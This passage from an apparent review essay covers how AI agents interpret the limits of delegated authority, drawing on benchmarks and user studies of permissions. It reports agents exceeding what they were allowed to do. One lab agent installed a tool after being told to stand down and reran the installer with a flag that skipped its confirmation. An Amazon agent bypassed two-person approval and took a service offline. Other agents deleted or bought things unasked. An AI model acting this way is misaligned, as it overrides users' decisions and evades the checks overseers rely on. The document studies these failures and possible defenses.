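A designer can't derive from these findings a single figure for how often people who use sweeping words intend to grant sweeping authority. The courts' treatment of powers of attorney suggests that people often include general words as padding, but the babysitter survey suggests that listeners take such words at close to full breadth. A speaker who knows this has a reason to state any limit she wants.

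The assistant's decision about the letters doesn't depend much on which is right. Before the woman spoke, the assistant put the probability that she wanted everything decided for her at 0.2. If she is one and a half times as likely to use sweeping words when she wants this as when she doesn't, the probability rises to 0.27, and under the original losses the assistant should answer just the routine letters. If she is six times as likely, it rises to 0.60 and the assistant should ask. She would have to be more than 36 times as likely to justify taking over everything at once. Nothing in the law, the surveys or the experiments suggests a ratio that high for a phrase as ordinary as "deal with my correspondence".

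The starting figure of 0.2 is harder to defend, because it should vary with the task. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel to an AI agent than health or professional matters. They wanted less automation where they expected it to make an activity less fulfilling. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. An assistant that used the same prior for invoices and letters to old friends, because both are communication, would ignore most of what makes people reluctant to delegate.

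People also give software permissions, which differ from instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that they cared whether they had allowed an agent's action, whether it matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. The babysitter's credit card combined the two, and an assistant also combines them if it treats the password to the woman's email account as a reason to write to everyone in her address book.

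The practitioners tended to understand agents through what they could see of them, which makes the older evidence harder to apply to AI assistants. A parent knows roughly what a babysitter can do in a weekend, and a principal who signs a power of attorney can picture the attorney at the bank. These expectations limit a grant without anyone having to mention them. The babysitter can take the children to only one amusement park at a time, and would probably be too tired for a second. An AI assistant with access to the woman's letters could answer thirty years of them within minutes, and she probably didn't have that in mind when she told it to deal with them.

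## What current assistants do with the limits of a request

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* opens with an invented case in which Emily asks an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent archives several threads and deletes some emails before giving her the list. Nothing it removed was important. The paper's benchmark, AuthorizationBench, measures how often agents do things their users never allowed, whether or not any damage follows.

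The researchers began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each they wrote an *authorization contract*,

A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of actions outside the authorization. For Emily, C would ask for a list of suggestions, and O would include deleting anything. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion in C, and out of authorization if it contains at least one action in O, so Emily's agent would score on both counts.

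The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They left the forbidden actions possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. They also checked that an agent could finish each task without taking those actions. Then they ran every task with four recent models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working), for a total of 6,864 runs.

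| Runs compared | Share out of authorization |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
| Worst configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low effort / high effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Overstepping would do direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

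Agents overstepped their limits in 19.1% of completed runs too, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had kept within them. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping. In single configurations it raised or lowered the rate by up to six percentage points, but none of those changes was statistically reliable.

Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions. Ordinary pressure might be an urgent item next to the task, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. In one run, the user wanted a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and was still looking when it ran out of steps.

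The paper infers that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what she authorized in one of them. That seems too strong, because the benchmark's tasks are based on known failures and each puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. But the benchmark also checks only for the actions listed for each task, so it misses any others. The limits of a request can also be unclear. A person checked 100 runs and disagreed with the language model's judgment on three. In one, the user had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person counted this as going beyond the request, but the model didn't.

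### Overstepping and misunderstanding

Suppose the woman with the letters asks, "Which of these magazines could I cancel?" An assistant that takes this as an order to cancel them has misunderstood her. Another assistant understands that she asked a question, and still cancels three of the magazines because it is 95% sure she would be glad. It may be right about her wishes, but it has done more than she asked. Under agency law, even a correct guess about her wishes would not give it the authority to cancel them.

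The two failures call for different remedies. A better model of how she talks would help the assistant that misunderstood her, and so would repeating the request back to her. Neither would restrain the assistant that overstepped. Better inference could make it overstep more often, because it acts whenever it is confident enough and would be confident more often. This is the main danger in the evidential reading when nothing else limits what the assistant may do. As with the birthday card, an assistant whose designers score only outcomes gives no weight to the fact that nobody told it to cancel anything.

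AuthorizationBench records actions, so its results don't show how much of the 19.2% came from each failure. The pressures in the benchmark suggest that both occur. Some come from the instruction itself, such as a phrase with two plausible meanings. Others leave the instruction clear, such as the forbidden shortcut or a bystander without authority who says the extra step would be kind.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 publicly reported incidents and found the same mixture. They coded 261 as *boundary violations*, in which the agent reached further or did more than the user thought she had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another, a student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave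 her blue eyes. The egg purchase looks like overstepping, but the photo edit looks more like a terrible guess at what "professional" meant. Public databases contain only what reporters and users thought worth reporting, so these counts don't show how common either failure is.

### What asking had to do with it

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of AuthorizationBench runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs. The agents chose whether to ask, so this difference doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping. Whatever made an agent ask in a particular run may also have made it careful in other ways. Some tasks may also make the limit easier to notice, which would both prompt a question and discourage the forbidden action.

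The researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject area, and the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs with a consultation. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that cautious models ask more and overstep less, but it doesn't rule out differences between tasks within a subject area or between runs. Measuring the effect of asking would require running the same tasks with agents randomly made to ask or prevented from asking.

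The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It answered every message, knew exactly which actions were out of bounds, and refused every one the agent proposed. The researchers say studies with real people are needed before anyone interprets the difference as a benefit of asking. Real users get tired, and the way an agent frames a question can influence their answers.

### "Be resourceful before asking"

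*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which a university laboratory used six AI agents for its daily work. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to ask first when it was uncertain, but also to "Be resourceful before asking." No rule established which instruction took priority.

One day the head of the laboratory asked about a software tool for developers. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, a second agent objected, and he decided against it. The second agent told the main one to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message. About six hours later, this happened:

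1. He forwarded a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion.
2. He asked whether there were any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a real configuration problem.
3. He said "continué", by which he usually meant "keep talking".
4. The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began in the same turn, without waiting for any.
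5. When the installer stopped for a confirmation, the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This added 107 unwanted components and overwrote the register of the agent's existing skills.
6. It installed another package for the whole computer, then tried a command that needed administrator rights. The computer refused.
7. He noticed, asked what it was installing and told it to stop. It stopped, twelve minutes after the sequence began.

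The second agent found the computer-wide package the next day but missed the rest of the damage, which was discovered only in a fuller review days later.

Cuadros and Maiga call this a *directive weighting error*, in which a general encouragement to be resourceful, made more salient by the forwarded thread, outweighed a specific instruction not to install this tool. They are describing what happened and don't claim to have found the mechanism. The agent gave a similar account afterwards, but they treat it as a retrospective self-report. This is a single case from a laboratory that had given its agent very wide access, and the agent had favoured the tool from the start. The logs show nothing comparable in about two weeks of earlier work with the same access.

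On the evidential reading, "continué" should hardly have mattered. Suppose that after the stand-down there was a 2% chance that he wanted the tool installed, and that he was three times as likely to say "continué" if he did. Hearing the word would raise the chance to about 6%. An assistant that installs the tool on those odds has either forgotten the stand-down or given one vague word far too much weight. An assistant can make either mistake when a prohibition exists only as a message in the conversation, because it has to remember the prohibition and weigh it again whenever it receives new information.

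### Too literal, and too ready to assume

An assistant can also fail by following a request too literally. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with simulated tools. One group of tasks tested for *rigid over-compliance*, in which an agent follows the literal instruction, ignores what the user obviously intends and leaves out a safeguard. An agent would fail in this way if its user said "Empty that folder" and it deleted the tax return she had saved there a minute earlier. Another group tested for false assumptions about details the user had left out. In one example, a user asks for a whole row of theatre seats for "the product leads", paid for with "the card we used last time", and the agent makes the booking without having been told who the product leads are or which of the account's three cards to use.

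On average across the 13 models, agents behaved safely in 38% of the runs that tested for literalness but only 7% of those that tested for false assumptions. GPT-5.1 did best on false assumptions, behaving safely in 26% of those runs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on both.

Figures for single models are less reliable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 71% on literalness and 6% on false assumptions in the main test. When Chen and colleagues retested it on ten selected cases of each kind, it scored 0% on literalness and 60% on false assumptions.

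Chen and colleagues tried to reduce false assumptions by instructing agents to look for ambiguity and high stakes, and to pause for confirmation when in doubt. Results improved for some models, but the gains were small and uneven because agents still had trouble recognizing when they needed to ask. Once an agent has filled a gap with a guess and stopped treating it as a guess, an instruction to ask when in doubt no longer prompts it to ask about that gap.

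Neither benchmark measures whether an agent asks needless questions. Chen and colleagues' tests of ordinary users counted pausing to confirm something ambiguous as safe, and AuthorizationBench's simulated user never objected to being interrupted. An agent that queried every detail could do very well on both and still be useless to a woman who handed over her letters so she could stop thinking about them.

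### Rules that users write in advance

If constant questions are a burden and inference is unreliable, users could set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 needed for the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

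One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had picked for review, which included all seven extra actions. The third group wrote rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model picked actions for review | Wrote rules first |
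| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Extra actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved everything, and about 14 points lower than that of people with the model's help, though the second difference wasn't reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the last participants only to the rules group, to increase its size, but leaving them out gives a similar result.

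The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 and then usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where every action in the simulated day was an extra one, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. They saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them, so the approval rates are hard to compare. But that can't explain the whole result, because the first row of the table counts every extra action in each group. They may have felt their rules had already dealt with the risky cases, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

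Approving an extra action can be reasonable. In the rules group, every participant the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes. A sensible person might well want that call, and her approval gives the assistant permission to make it. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, participants said what they wanted done in particular examples. When the assistant later asked about 56 extra actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24.

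These results also suggest that AuthorizationBench may make asking look more useful than it is, because its simulated user refused every forbidden action. Yan's participants let about 40% of the extra actions through even when they had to approve each one, and they also refused some actions their tasks required. However, nothing real was at stake for them, and the whole simulated day took a few minutes.

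### Permissions outside language

Developers can also put limits in the assistant's written instructions. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pressed them to do something unsafe. In half the runs, the instructions said that the agent was trusted to work independently. In the others, they stressed the limits of its authority and prohibited exceeding them. The stricter wording reduced unsafe behaviour for most kinds of risk, but agents still behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs across both conditions. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

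A different approach is to keep permissions out of the conversation. The assistant goes on inferring what its user wants from everything she says and does, but it can act only within a set of actions, G, that she has explicitly granted. It chooses

the action a in G with the highest value of Σ P(θ | evidence) · r(a; θ),

where θ is a candidate reward function, as before. Her words and habits change the probabilities. Only a deliberate step outside the conversation, such as altering a setting in her email account, changes G.

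Suppose the assistant in the letters example has become 98% sure that she wants everything decided for her, with 1% each on sorting and routine letters. With the original rewards, running the whole correspondence has an expected reward of 9.1, compared with 5.0 for answering the routine letters. An assistant limited only by its estimates would therefore run all of it, including her letters to friends. If G covers only the routine letters, the assistant answers those and can tell her that it would do more if she changed the setting. If its estimate is right, she loses about 4 until she changes it. If she wanted only the routine letters answered, the limit has prevented an outcome worth −30.

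Software can enforce such limits when agents use tools through structured requests. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that such a request names an operation and its details, so the receiving service can check who is calling, refuse what isn't allowed and keep a record. This is harder when an agent works through a screen with a mouse and keyboard. They also separate how well a model chooses its actions from how much authority it has, since a model can be given powerful passwords, or none, regardless of its ability.

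Programmers already use permissions of this kind. Yan notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, enforces "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for particular commands, files and internet domains, and that OpenAI's Codex combines fixed policies with a sandbox, an isolated area that its programs can't leave. Cuadros and Maiga also propose turning a past refusal into a limit that the computer enforces, and requiring new permission each time an agent moves to a more powerful kind of operation. In their laboratory, the only limit that stopped the agent without human help was its lack of administrator rights, which the computer denied it.

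One drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide what to grant, and Yan's participants put that decision off. Yan suggests that the system could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always letting the assistant write to one particular person. For actions the user can undo, it could start a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

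The categories also have to match what people care about. "May send email" covers both a note to the dentist and a letter of condolence to Helen. The woman could protect her friends by listing the addresses the assistant may write to, but then it couldn't answer a plumber she has never used before. A list of addresses also can't control whether a letter is warm or cold, so within G she still depends on the assistant's judgement.

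A system that applies rules to tools still has to interpret language to work out which tools each rule covers. Yan built a program that used a language model to categorize tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. Yan didn't test descriptions written to deceive the program, and concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security barrier on its own.

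Explicit grants can also be too wide. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon agent called Kiro that inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A grant can also turn out to be too narrow when circumstances change. If the woman is in hospital when her bills are due, an assistant without permission to pay them will leave them unpaid, even if she would clearly want them paid. She could prepare by letting the assistant pay known bills up to a certain amount, or by naming a friend who can widen the grant, but only if she thinks of it beforehand.

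A user's permissions set the most that an assistant may do, but she can ask for less. If she lets it delete email and then only asks which messages she could delete, the permission setting won't stop it from deleting them.
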